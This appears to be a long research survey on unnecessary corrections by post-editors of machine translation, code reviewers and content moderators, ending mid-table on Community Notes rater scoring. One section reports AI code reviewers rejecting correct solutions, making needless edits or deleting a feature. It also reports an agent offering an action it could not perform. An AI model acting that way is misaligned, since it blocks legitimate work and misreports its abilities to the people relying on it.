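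In *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019) asked 33 translation students to lightly post-edit a 385-word text machine-translated from English into Finnish. Each student received a third of the text from a neural system, a third from a rule-based one and a third from a statistical one. The instructions were to keep as much of the draft as possible and to change sentence structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the texts and agreed on whether an edit was necessary about 90% of the time.

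| System | All edits | Necessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary edits that introduced an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1,667 | 1,044 | 623 (37%) | 47 |
| Rule-based | 1,972 | 708 | 1,264 (64%) | 64 |
| Statistical | 1,499 | 1,069 | 430 (29%) | 37 |

Overall, 45% of the edits were unnecessary. About 6% of the unnecessary edits made a correct passage wrong, so most of them took extra work but didn't make the translation less accurate.

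The experiment's design probably caused some of these edits. Finnish has separate singular and plural forms of "you". The rule-based system always used the plural and the statistical one the singular, so the form of address changed partway through every student's text. Some students made it consistent, and the researchers counted this as unnecessary because consistency is a matter of style. The rule-based system also kept many pronouns that Finnish speakers can leave out, and students often deleted them. Koponen and colleagues suggest that where nearly everyone made the same unnecessary change, students may have been trying to make a stilted text more readable. Such changes went beyond the students' instructions, but readers might well have appreciated them.

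Koponen and Salmi analysed five of the 33 students in an earlier pilot study. The student who changed the most words (169) made 17 edits that were both unnecessary and wrong, the highest number in the group. The student who changed the fewest (89) made 7 such edits but accounted for more than half of the errors that the five students overlooked.

Stasimioti and Sosoni studied 20 translators who corrected Greek drafts that Google Translate had produced in 2018. Ten had more than five years of experience and ten had three years or less. The task was full post-editing, but the guidelines ruled out stylistic changes. Redundant edits made up 5.7% of the items assessed for the experienced translators and 3.1% for the novices. Stasimioti and Sosoni conclude that experienced translators tend to overcorrect.

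However, the experienced translators also made more of the necessary corrections and missed fewer errors (7.7% of items, compared with 12.1%). The redundant category leaves out unnecessary edits that introduced an error, which novices made more often. With those included, unnecessary edits made up a similar share of each group's edits (about 28% for the experienced translators and 29% for the novices), even though the experienced translators changed more of the text. They finished sooner, in about 7 minutes per text compared with 9 for the novices. A single annotator classified all the edits, so small differences between the groups are uncertain.

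### Newer systems and new ways of presenting the draft

Large language models now produce much more fluent drafts. For *BlAInded by Fluency* (2026), Scourneau and De Faria Pires had GPT-5.0 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and natural French. Twelve master's students then did full post-editing, six on each version. Two professional translators had already agreed on 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the more idiomatic one.

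The same two professionals separately classified the students' edits. Where the draft had no error, an edit could add value, make no difference or introduce an error, and only edits that made no difference counted as unnecessary. One annotator judged 83 of the students' 343 changes unnecessary and the other 88, about a quarter in each case. They also judged that 70 and 78 changes, respectively, had improved a passage that contained no error. Under De Almeida's test, those would also count as preferential, bringing the share to nearly half. Rates of unnecessary editing from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

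The two annotators counted similar totals of unnecessary edits but disagreed about which draft had more. The first found 37 in the plain draft and 46 in the idiomatic one, while the second found 57 and 31. It is therefore unclear whether a more fluent draft leads to more needless changes. Fluency did make errors harder to catch, as students missed 49% of the errors in the plain draft and 71% of those in the idiomatic one, while still changing passages that were fine.

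*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting suspected errors changes what professionals edit. Of the 42 professionals in the trial, 24 edited the same medical abstracts and social media posts, 12 in Italian and 12 in Dutch. The others helped prepare the highlights or judged the results. In each language, three editors saw no highlights, and the other nine saw highlights based on earlier translators' edits, a trained error detector or the translation system's own uncertainty.

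The Italian translators edited about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. The Dutch translators edited 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may explain the contrast, but with three translators in each group, personal habits could account for much of it. The rates for the two languages were closer with highlights, so highlights may also give translators an idea of how much they should change.

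Sarti and colleagues did not classify edits by necessity, so it is unclear whether the extra Italian edits were needed. Some highlights were useful. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the texts, such as a missing "not", and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them. Translators who saw no highlights were also more likely to edit the words highlighted for others than the rest of the text, so many highlights fell on words that translators would have changed anyway.

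Two further studies varied where the draft came from. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation*, gave 16 Chinese students a news text and a literary text in English. Each student received one text translated by DeepL and one translated by a human, with equal numbers of errors. The students guessed the source of each text and then revised it. The quality of their revisions depended on the type of text and on the source they believed it had. But the students formed these beliefs themselves, and a student who noticed more errors might both correct more of them and be more likely to suspect a machine.

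Daems and Macken avoided this problem in a 2020 experiment, which Li and Daems summarise, by misleading professional translators about whether a person or a machine had produced the translations. The professionals made the most changes to machine translations that they believed a person had written, and these texts also improved the most. If distrust of machines caused heavy editing, they should have changed these texts less. But the label may also have changed what they thought the job was, because post-editing guidelines usually call for minimal changes.

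### Why translators change correct text

Part of the explanation is probably that translators learn to write text that reads well, but in light post-editing they are supposed to leave clumsy sentences alone. The Finnish results fit this account, since many students removed the same superfluous pronouns. Other edits reflect one person's taste. For example, all three systems translated "how" as *miten*, and only one of the 33 students replaced it with the synonym *kuinka*.

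Unclear instructions also contribute. Koponen and Salmi describe a study by Flanagan and Christensen in which three trainees understood the rules on grammar and meaning but interpreted those on style differently. The trainees later said they had spent a lot of time on unnecessary stylistic changes. Clearer instructions would not solve the whole problem. Stasimioti and Sosoni explicitly told their participants not to make stylistic changes and checked in interviews beforehand that they had studied the guidelines, but the participants still made redundant edits.

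The way translators are paid could encourage or discourage needless edits. Translators paid by the hour can make changes based on preference without losing income, and those paid by the edit would earn more by changing more. A fixed fee for the text discourages needless edits because they take up the translator's own time. None of these studies varied pay, so they cannot show how much it matters.

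Translators may also want to show their skill. A translator who returns a good draft almost unchanged may worry that the client will question the fee, much as the annotators in Almog's experiments worried about how their use of AI would look. No study here separates this motive from the others. The Finnish students edited their texts in courses that the researchers taught and may have wanted to impress them, but there was no comparison group without such an audience.

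It is hard to tell from edits alone why a reviser made them. Li and Daems cite work by Macken and colleagues on a machine-translated literary text that one person post-edited and another then revised. The post-editor mostly corrected the machine's errors, while the reviser mostly made preferential changes, such as improvements to style. A reviser who finds few errors left may make such changes to justify the job, but a publisher would also want a reviser to polish the style of a literary text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling only half of the revisers that the publisher will see every change marked.

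### When every edit counts as an error

Needless edits also do harm after the translator has finished, because companies and researchers use edits to measure how good a translation system is. A common measure is HTER, a form of translation edit rate. It is the smallest number of word-level changes needed to turn the draft into the corrected text, divided by the number of words in the corrected text. Inserting, deleting, replacing or moving a word each counts as one change. The pump sentence has two changes in six words, for an HTER of 33%, although the machine made only one error.

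Suppose a translator makes 20 edits to a text that is 100 words long after correction, and 5 of those edits are preferential. HTER is 20%, but the translator corrected only 15 errors, so the score overstates the number of corrected errors by a third. If the translator also missed 5 errors, the draft contained 20, and the score would be right only because the preferential edits happened to offset the missed errors.

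Preferential edits also make improvement in the system look smaller than it is. Suppose the next version makes 5 errors in the same text instead of 15, and the translator corrects them all and again makes 5 preferential edits. Errors have fallen by two-thirds, but HTER has only halved, to 10%. Even a draft with no errors would score 5% if the translator made the same number of preferential edits.

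In the Finnish data, this reversed a comparison between systems. Students edited 45% of the words in the rule-based system's output, 43% in the neural system's and 42% in the statistical system's, so the rule-based system looks slightly worse than the others. If we count only necessary edits and the errors that students missed, the figures are 18%, 28% and 32%, and the rule-based system is clearly the best. A client who wanted natural prose might still prefer another system, since many of the unnecessary edits were responses to stilted Finnish. But an edit count doesn't separate awkward style from wrong meaning, and a developer needs to know which to fix.

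The same confusion can enter training data. If a company trains its system on the corrected pump sentence, the training treats "start" as a mistake, just like "Always". This is useful if "activate" is the company's preferred term, but if it is one translator's habit, the system picks up the habit as though it were a correction. Translators' preferences can also conflict. Some of the Finnish students changed "you" from plural to singular and others did the reverse, so a system trained on their work would get contradictory examples. None of these studies trained a system on its participants' edits, so the size of the damage is unknown.

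An error detector trained on translators' edits could also lead to more edits. If translators often replace an acceptable word, the detector may start highlighting it, and the Italian results suggest that some translators edit more when they see highlights. Their extra edits would then go into the next round of training as further evidence that the word was wrong.

Having several people edit the same draft removes some of this noise. For one set of highlights, Sarti and colleagues had three translators edit each text and marked only the passages that at least two had changed. This filters out one person's habits but not a shared preference, such as the Finnish students' dislike of redundant pronouns. Listing the errors before anyone edits, as Scourneau and De Faria Pires did, deals with shared preferences too, because the list does not depend on what the editors chose to change. But it takes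 more expert time, and someone still has to decide what counts as an error and what is only a preference.

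## Code reviewers who comment on trivial matters

Software developers usually have a colleague check new code before it becomes part of a product. Like translators, these reviewers can ask for changes that only reflect their taste. They usually write a comment rather than make the change themselves, and the author of the code has to respond, so a needless comment takes up two people's time.

### From proposed change to approval

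A developer who wants to change a program submits the new code with a short description. On GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, developers call this submission a pull request. Reviewers read the changed lines and comment on any that concern them. The developer revises the code and resubmits it, or explains why it should stay as it is. Two to four rounds are not unusual. Once enough reviewers have approved, the developer merges the change into the project's main code.

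A "nit" is a comment on a trivial matter, such as indentation, a spelling mistake or the name of a variable. Suppose new code divides a customer's total spending by the number of orders and stores the result in a variable called "x". Asking the author to rename it "average_order" is a nit, because the name doesn't affect how the program works. A comment that the program crashes for customers with no orders reports a functional defect, meaning that the program does the wrong thing.

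### Which comments authors find useful

Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*. They asked seven developers to rate 145 comments on their own code, and the developers found almost 69% at least somewhat useful. The developers valued reports of functional defects most. They also rated nits, or comments on trivial matters, "useful" or "somewhat useful", because fixing them helps to maintain the code in the long run. The comments they called useless were mainly false alarms, praise, remarks about future work and questions from reviewers who wanted to understand the code.

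Bosu and colleagues then classified another 844 comments by hand and trained a program to tell useful comments from the rest. In tests, about 89% of the comments it labelled useful were useful, and it found 85% of the useful ones. They ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects, and it labelled 65.5% of them useful, with little difference between projects.

That percentage is a poor measure of how many comments were needless. The program relied most on whether the author had later changed the code within one line of the comment, so it largely measured whether authors complied. An author who needs the reviewer's approval may accept a pointless new name because that is quicker than arguing. The researchers also decided to count nits as useful, partly because they often led to changes. But a question that taught the reviewer how the code works counted as useless.

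Reviewers made more useful comments on files they had reviewed before. Depending on the project, 65% to 71% of their comments on those files were useful, compared with 32% to 37% on files they had never reviewed. The share kept rising until about the fifth review. It was also lowest among new employees in their first three months. Bosu and colleagues suggest that reviewers who don't know a file's design ask more questions and report problems that aren't there. New employees may also be keener to make an impression. The study didn't compare them with long-serving colleagues on equally unfamiliar files, which would help to separate the two explanations.

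### What reviews change

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and a German software company classified more than 1,400 changes that programmers made to code during review (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, 2014). The changes came from two projects: ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. About three-quarters of the changes made the code easier to understand or maintain without affecting what it did, and the rest altered its behaviour. Edits to the explanatory notes that programmers leave in code were the largest group, at about 20%, and new names made up about 10%.

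Reviewers' comments prompted 78% to 90% of the changes. Nobody had requested the rest in writing, and ConQAT's developers said almost all of their unrequested changes were the author's own idea. Authors made such changes only when a reviewer had also commented on something in the same task. Perhaps a comment makes authors reread their code, so even a trivial one could help them find a serious mistake. But large or difficult tasks might also lead to both kinds of change, and Beller and colleagues did not investigate further.

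Open-source developers do not seem to get the comments they value most. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, sorted 2,500 comments from a project in OpenDev, a large open-source community, and asked 160 of the community's developers how useful they found each type. These are some of the results:

| Type of comment | Share of comments | Average usefulness (out of 5) |
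|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong functionality | 0.5% | 4.4 |
| Failure to catch invalid data | 3.7% | 4.2 |
| Faulty logic | 2.3% | 4.1 |
| A different approach | 8.5% | 4.0 |
| Question about the code | 13.6% | 4.0 |
| Documentation | 33.3% | 3.7 |
| Names | 3.5% | 3.4 |
| Layout, such as blank lines | 3.9% | 2.9 |

Fewer than 20% of comments concerned functional problems. But the developers gave comments on documentation a fairly good score, and they disagreed widely about whether comments on layout were useful. They also rated questions much more highly than the Microsoft developers did.

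Turzo and Bosu found that a reviewer's experience with the file made no significant difference to how useful their comments were, unlike at Microsoft. The two studies measured usefulness slightly differently, since Turzo and Bosu gave a comment more credit if it was a type that developers valued.

Turzo and Bosu also found that reviewers were more likely to comment on documentation instead of functional defects when a file contained more explanatory notes. They think this may be because improving the wording takes less effort. A reviewer who is short of time or doesn't fully understand a change can still spot a spelling mistake. Reviews could therefore contain many trivial comments even if no reviewer cared about looking busy.

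### Trivial comments that are not needless

A trivial comment concerns something of little importance, but it is needless only if following it would not improve the code by the project's standards. Renaming "x" to "average_order" is trivial, yet it saves the next programmer a moment's thought. Changing "average_order" to "mean_order" is probably needless, unless the rest of the project already uses "mean".

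A developer at the software company 37signals defends small comments, arguing that good names make code easier to understand and that consistent code is easier to maintain. The developer says comments on pull requests also teach the company's style to both newcomers and experienced staff. For example, the developer learned a shorter command from a colleague's review and later recommended it to someone else. Each comment is trivial on its own, but the developer argues that together they keep the quality of the code high.

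The blog post *Stop Nitpicking in Code Reviews* makes the opposing argument. If a review contains five nits, or minor comments, and one critical problem, the critical problem can seem less important or escape notice while the programmer is busy with the rest. The blogger used to write as many as a dozen nits for every major concern. A colleague proposed that the team give up nits for a month. The blogger resisted at first, but by the end of the month the improvement was so clear that the team barely discussed whether to go back. Relations with colleagues also improved, because people had resented the nits.

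This is an anecdote without measurements. The team did not count how many serious problems its reviews caught before and after, and it had no comparison group. A month is also too short to show what happens to a codebase without nits, because inconsistencies build up slowly, though a couple of years later the blogger felt that the code had not suffered. To test whether nits bury serious comments, a company could hold back the nits in randomly chosen reviews until the author had dealt with everything else, then compare how many serious defects reached the finished product with and without the delay.

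The two developers disagree less about matters that software can check. The blogger recommends automating whatever a reviewer would otherwise nitpick, and adds that people mind a correction less when it comes from a tool. The developer at 37signals also expects tools to take care of formatting, but says the most interesting conventions can't be checked automatically. ConQAT's developers used an automatic code formatter and their reviews led to few layout changes, which supports automating at least that part.

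### Commenting in order to be seen

There is little evidence on whether reviewers comment in order to be seen reviewing. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) reports interviews with software engineers about their motivations, in which one mentioned personal integrity and a desire for recognition of his standards. That desire might equally lead to more trivial comments or more careful reviews, and the interviews did not connect engineers' motives with the comments they made.

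Managers could give reviewers a motive to comment on trivial matters by how they measure reviews. Bosu and colleagues report that one of the top requests from teams at Microsoft was a way to track how effective feedback was. One manager wanted to know whether a comment had resulted in "a change that wouldn't have been there before". A reviewer who carefully checked sound code and approved it would get no credit on that measure. The easiest way to get credit would be to request small changes that authors will make without arguing. Bosu and colleagues did not examine whether any team rewarded its reviewers this way.

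Some of the Delft results are evidence against a strong urge to intervene. In two of the three samples that Beller and colleagues examined, more than half of the tasks passed review without changes. They also analysed 973 tasks at ConQAT and found that the number of changes depended on the size and type of the task, but not significantly on who reviewed it. If some reviewers had felt a greater need to prove themselves, they would probably have asked for more changes. But some of ConQAT's developers had worked together for more than eight years, so they may have had little to prove, and this comparison would not detect a need that all reviewers shared equally.

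None of these studies isolates the motive, because none varied who would see the comments, for example by hiding randomly chosen reviews from managers.

### Human review of AI-written code

Reviewers now have far more code to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes and submits code, opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release. In open-source projects, people often do not look at AI's work at all, though we might expect them to intervene heavily if they felt a need to prove their worth beside it.

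*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% received no review, and 59% of the rest were reviewed only by other AI agents, so a person reviewed about 16% of the total. In projects that had pull requests from both people and AI, people reviewed about 30% of all AI-written requests and 31% of all human-written ones, so the low rate of human review is not necessarily because AI wrote the requests.

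In these projects, about 26% of people's comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. Duma and colleagues counted most other comments as human review, including remarks such as "thanks" and "done", so the count overstates how much people evaluated the code.

Projects accept most AI-written code that they decide on. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests from AI agents and 91.0% of those from people. Most rejections had to do with the project rather than faults in the code, such as when another developer had already made the change or the request was too large. Projects merged a similar share of AI-written and human-written requests without revision. Other researchers have found higher acceptance rates for some AI agents than for people. *3100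 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* attributes such conflicting results largely to which agents and projects each study included.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. Conversations that a person began about AI-written code contained 11.8% more comments than those about human-written code. After the reviewer's opening comments, 17.5% of the conversations about AI-written code ended with a related change, compared with 47.6% for human-written code.

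Zhong and colleagues suggest that reviewers may need some of their extra comments to find out whether an agent can do what it proposes, so more discussion with fewer immediate changes isn't necessarily a sign of needless commenting. In one conversation, a reviewer asked an AI agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then explained that it could not create pull requests. The exchange went on for 16 turns, and the reviewer finally asked the agent to say when it couldn't do something before offering to do it.

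Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If they were still unsure about a change, 19% would block it if a person had written it and 44% if AI had. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed all automated checks. This was true of all eight types of change in the survey, including routine ones.

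Some of this strictness may be needless, but it has a practical reason. A human author can usually explain why the code looks as it does and will be there to fix it later. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, twice the share for human-written code.

Reviewers may also behave differently from how they say they do. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents repeated existing code nearly twice as much as people did, yet reviewers were more neutral or positive towards AI-written pull requests. The researchers suspect that reviewers are less vigilant when code looks plausible and passes its tests. If so, the reviewers relied too much on AI and should have asked for more changes.

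### Whether the label "AI" alters the verdict

AI-written and human-written code can differ in many ways, so researchers have also shown reviewers the same code under different labels. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers at Microsoft review four pieces of code each. The researchers randomly labelled each piece as written with or without AI, and by a junior or a very senior engineer.

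The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on the number of comments they wrote. The junior label made them rate identical code as worse and its author as less competent, but did not change the number of comments. Reviewers can therefore be biased against an author without intervening more.

The result conflicts with the 9% penalty in perceived competence that Gai and colleagues found for engineers who used AI at a large Chinese technology company. Butler and colleagues point out that that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI, while 98% of the engineers at Microsoft used it to write code. Some of their participants may also have overlooked the AI label, though others clearly noticed it. Participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the label and in 7 of 236 on code without it.

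Rahman and colleagues summarize other experiments, which had mixed results. In one with 385 developers, the label did not clearly affect whether they accepted a revision, although they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an older study, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept code labeled as machine-written. In a third, 28 participants checked code more thoroughly when they knew an AI had written it, and did better work as a result, so a stricter response to the label isn't always a bias.

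These experiments only weakly test whether reviewers comment to justify their role. The engineers at Microsoft were judging code from strangers, and their comments had no consequences for their careers. Some did not feel obliged to comment even though researchers were watching, and left no comments on code with planted bugs until Butler and colleagues required at least one.

### AI reviewers that reject correct code

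AI models also review code, and they too find fault with work that is correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. The models had to judge whether the solution met the requirements without running it. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rejected correct solutions from two standard collections of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP:

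| What the model had to provide | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 26% | 36% |
| Verdict and explanation | 59% | 74% |
| Verdict, explanation and corrected code | 73% | 88% |

With the shortest instructions, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty solutions to the MBPP tasks. With the longest, it accepted almost none but rejected 267 more correct ones. Judged by these two errors alone, the longest instructions are worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program does at least 14 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

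The effect was weaker in other models, and one rejected fewer correct solutions when it had to explain its verdict. The models' reasons also differed from human nits in that they rarely concerned style. Of the explained false rejections, 48% cited a logic error that did not exist, and another 14% cited a requirement that did not exist.

Newer models also make needless changes. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models by asking them to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 attempts per model. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of its attempts and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1, the most expensive of the three, made unnecessary edits in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the models worked with a separate checking program, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 attempts. Five pull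 requests are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the models can leave correct code alone when they have a reliable signal that it is correct.

An apparent false alarm can be a valid objection. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that most false alarms by Claude 5.5 models were about behaviour that the project's official fix also had. The models may have been wrong to object, or the official fix may have had the same weakness. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a few cases in which an AI judge rejected code that had passed its tests but was faulty.

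AI reviewers miss real defects as well as raising false alarms. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found that even the best systems they tested detected only about a third of known defects. In the open-source conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. These figures are not error rates, because developers may have ignored some good suggestions.

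### Why more rejections did not bring more improvement

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after each rejection. The tasks were 100 olympiad mathematics problems rather than programs, so the answers were easy to check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once. A reviewing model then accepted the answer or rejected it with a critique, and Gemini could revise each rejected answer once. Every reviewer saw the same initial answers, of which 52 were right.

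| Reviewer | Answers rejected | Rejected answers that were wrong | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 59 | 41 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini rejected the most answers, including 18 of the 52 right ones, but its reviews did not improve accuracy significantly. Gpt-oss-20b rejected fewer than half as many answers and produced the largest gain. About 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with 69% of those Gemini rejected.

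Gemini kept its original answer after 15 of its 18 false rejections and replaced a right answer with a wrong one after the other three. If it had switched to a wrong answer all 18 times, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. A human author who needs a reviewer's approval may find it harder to ignore a mistaken comment.

The experiment was small, and the difference in final accuracy between the two better reviewers could be due to chance. Tanveer counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were unreadable as acceptances, so the model might have rejected more answers if those reviews had been readable. The difference in false rejections, 18 against 1, is much too large to be due to chance, though the unreadable reviews may account for a little of it.

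Like the forecasting software JudgeCast, these models had no role to justify, so human pride cannot explain why they rejected correct work. Other causes include the instruction to "review and fix", which implies that something needs fixing. Models also misread code or lack information about the project. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers reported that AI reviewers made incorrect comments because the reviewers lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Microsoft's reviewers similarly did worse on files that were new to them.

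People could make needless comments for the same reasons as the models, but they may also have other motives, such as pride. *More Code, Less Reuse* notes that developers train models to produce responses that people prefer and perceive as helpful. If people tend to prefer reviews that find problems, this training could encourage a model to find fault without giving it any wish to look useful.

Researchers could directly test how instructions affect people by giving programmers the same correct code and keeping the results anonymous. They would ask half the programmers to find and fix the code's problems and the other half to decide whether it needs any change. If the first group made more needless changes, the instruction would be responsible, since neither group would have an audience to impress.

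## Content moderators and the scoring of their decisions

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media break the company's rules. For many of them, a quality auditor checks a sample of their decisions and gives them an accuracy score. To score well, a moderator has to make the decisions the auditor would make, which discourages overriding an AI system just to be noticed.

### From a flagged post to a score

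*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) describes Facebook's use of about 15,000 moderators, most of whom worked for outside contractors. AI systems and users flagged more than three million items a day. The AI removed some automatically, and moderators judged others. Moderators could ignore the flag, delete the post or mark it as disturbing, which covered it with a warning. A moderator who ignored a flag from the AI was overriding the AI. Christopher Gray, a former moderator in Dublin, told Barrett that team leaders expected a decision every 30 to 60 seconds, or 600 to 800 in a shift. Facebook says its contractors did not enforce quotas.

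Auditors then rechecked a sample of the decisions. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes this kind of sampling as a common way to measure quality. Apart from technical failures, the guide lists three kinds of error: acting on a post that breaks no rule, leaving up a post that breaks one, and taking the wrong action or citing the wrong policy. Companies can also slip posts with known answers into the queue, or study appeals, which mostly reveal wrongful removals.

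Facebook generally set its moderation sites an accuracy target of 98%. Moderators had to pick a reason for each decision from a long menu, and a wrong reason counted as an error even if the decision was right. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, say they lost their jobs because their scores slipped to the mid-90s. Yet Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had written in 2018 that moderators were wrong in more than 10% of cases. Either many moderators were missing the target, or the auditors counted errors differently from whoever produced Zuckerberg's figure.

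The score measures how often the moderator agrees with the auditor, who also makes mistakes. Suppose a moderator is right about 98% of posts and an auditor, judging independently, is right about 95%. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2% of the time. The moderator's accuracy meets the 98% target, but the score falls almost five points short.

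The score also depends on luck. If the auditor never makes a mistake but checks only 50 decisions, the same moderator has a 26% chance of having two or more errors among them, and so of scoring 96% or less.

People can also interpret the same definition very differently. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetoric in research papers, four people checked the same 151 items for straw men, meaning rebuttals of claims nobody had made. They found 7, 12, 40 and 42. If the person who found 7 had audited the one who found 42, the score could have been at most 77%. Platforms' rules are more detailed than a definition of a straw man, but *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), a paper from Google, still describes human error and subjective measurement as inherent in many audits.

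### Getting points back

Moderators could contest an auditor's mark, which they called "getting your points back". Gray once deleted an image of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest, believing it showed a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead. After a long argument, the auditor's view prevailed, and Facebook restored the image.

Clifford Jeudy, who moderated at a site in Tampa, Florida, estimates that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned by disputing them. That success rate would raise a moderator's score from 94% to 98%, roughly the difference between dismissal and meeting the target. Another Tampa moderator, Debrynna Garrett, described loud arguments and an occasional fist fight over these marks.

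If Jeudy's estimate is typical, many of the auditors' interventions were needless, or at least hard to defend. But an auditor may also withdraw a correct mark to end an argument, particularly at a site where arguments turn violent. The accounts come from a few former moderators, including Gray and Garrett, who were suing Facebook. The company's vice president for outsourcing told Barrett that such complaints did not match what he had seen on visits.

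None of the moderators gave evidence of why auditors marked so many decisions wrong. Valera Zaicev, who worked in Dublin, said auditing grew more intense after a move to a contractor's building, where the daily target also rose from 60–80 items to 350. Moderators who have to work more than four times as fast will probably make more real errors, so stricter auditing does not by itself show that auditors were trying to look busy.

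### Who reviews what in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since moved much of this work to large language models. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI already did half of the company's content review in June 2026. The 90% in the headline is a share of the workload for certain formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). People usually still handle users' appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Moderators therefore increasingly check decisions that someone has challenged.

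Meta says that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violations and found 10% more violations. Employees say the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both could be true, since an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. The comparison also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta trained its current model on human moderators' decisions, according to *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (RedUSERS, 2026), so the model may have learned any habits that moderators picked up from their auditors.

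### The pressure to agree

The annotators in Almog's experiments expected an evaluator to think less of them for following the AI, so they followed it less. A moderator whose score depends on agreeing with an auditor has the opposite incentive. Suppose a moderator is 70% sure that a post is allowed, but auditors have been strict about similar posts and there is a 60% chance they will call this one a violation. Leaving the post up is more likely to be right, but a moderator who wants a good score will remove it, because removal has a 60% chance of matching the auditor's decision.

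If auditors usually side with the AI, the safe choice for moderators is to accept its decision. Scoring moderators by how often they agree with auditors can therefore reduce needless overrides, but it also discourages useful ones. Moderators who know something the auditor doesn't, such as the local meaning of a slur, have the most to lose by acting on it.

### When X began scoring its raters

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), has used this kind of scoring with volunteers. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that contributors write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and a separate pool of contributors rates how helpful the notes are. About 90% of notes never appear publicly, according to the news site Indicator. AI systems now also write notes.

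In September 2022 the platform introduced a score called Rating Impact. It rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the public record of notes and ratings to compare contributors' behavior before and after the change.

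A simple majority does not decide whether a note appears. The platform's algorithm models each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

rating = μ + h + i + f × g.

Here μ is a constant for the whole platform, h is the rater's general leniency and i is the note's helpfulness. The numbers f and g place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so f × g is positive when they are on the same side. Suppose μ is 0.2, h is 0.1, and a note has i = 0.3 and g = 0.6. The predicted rating is then 0.9 from a rater at f = 0.5 and 0.3 from a rater at f = −0.5. This gap comes from viewpoint and doesn't count towards the note's helpfulness, which is only 0.3. The note stays hidden because i has to reach 0.4.

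Alimohammadi and colleagues estimated these values by running the algorithm on the data week by week, and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. "Minority" means the smaller of the two groups of raters on the viewpoint scale.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters in the minority group | 41.6% | 36.2% |
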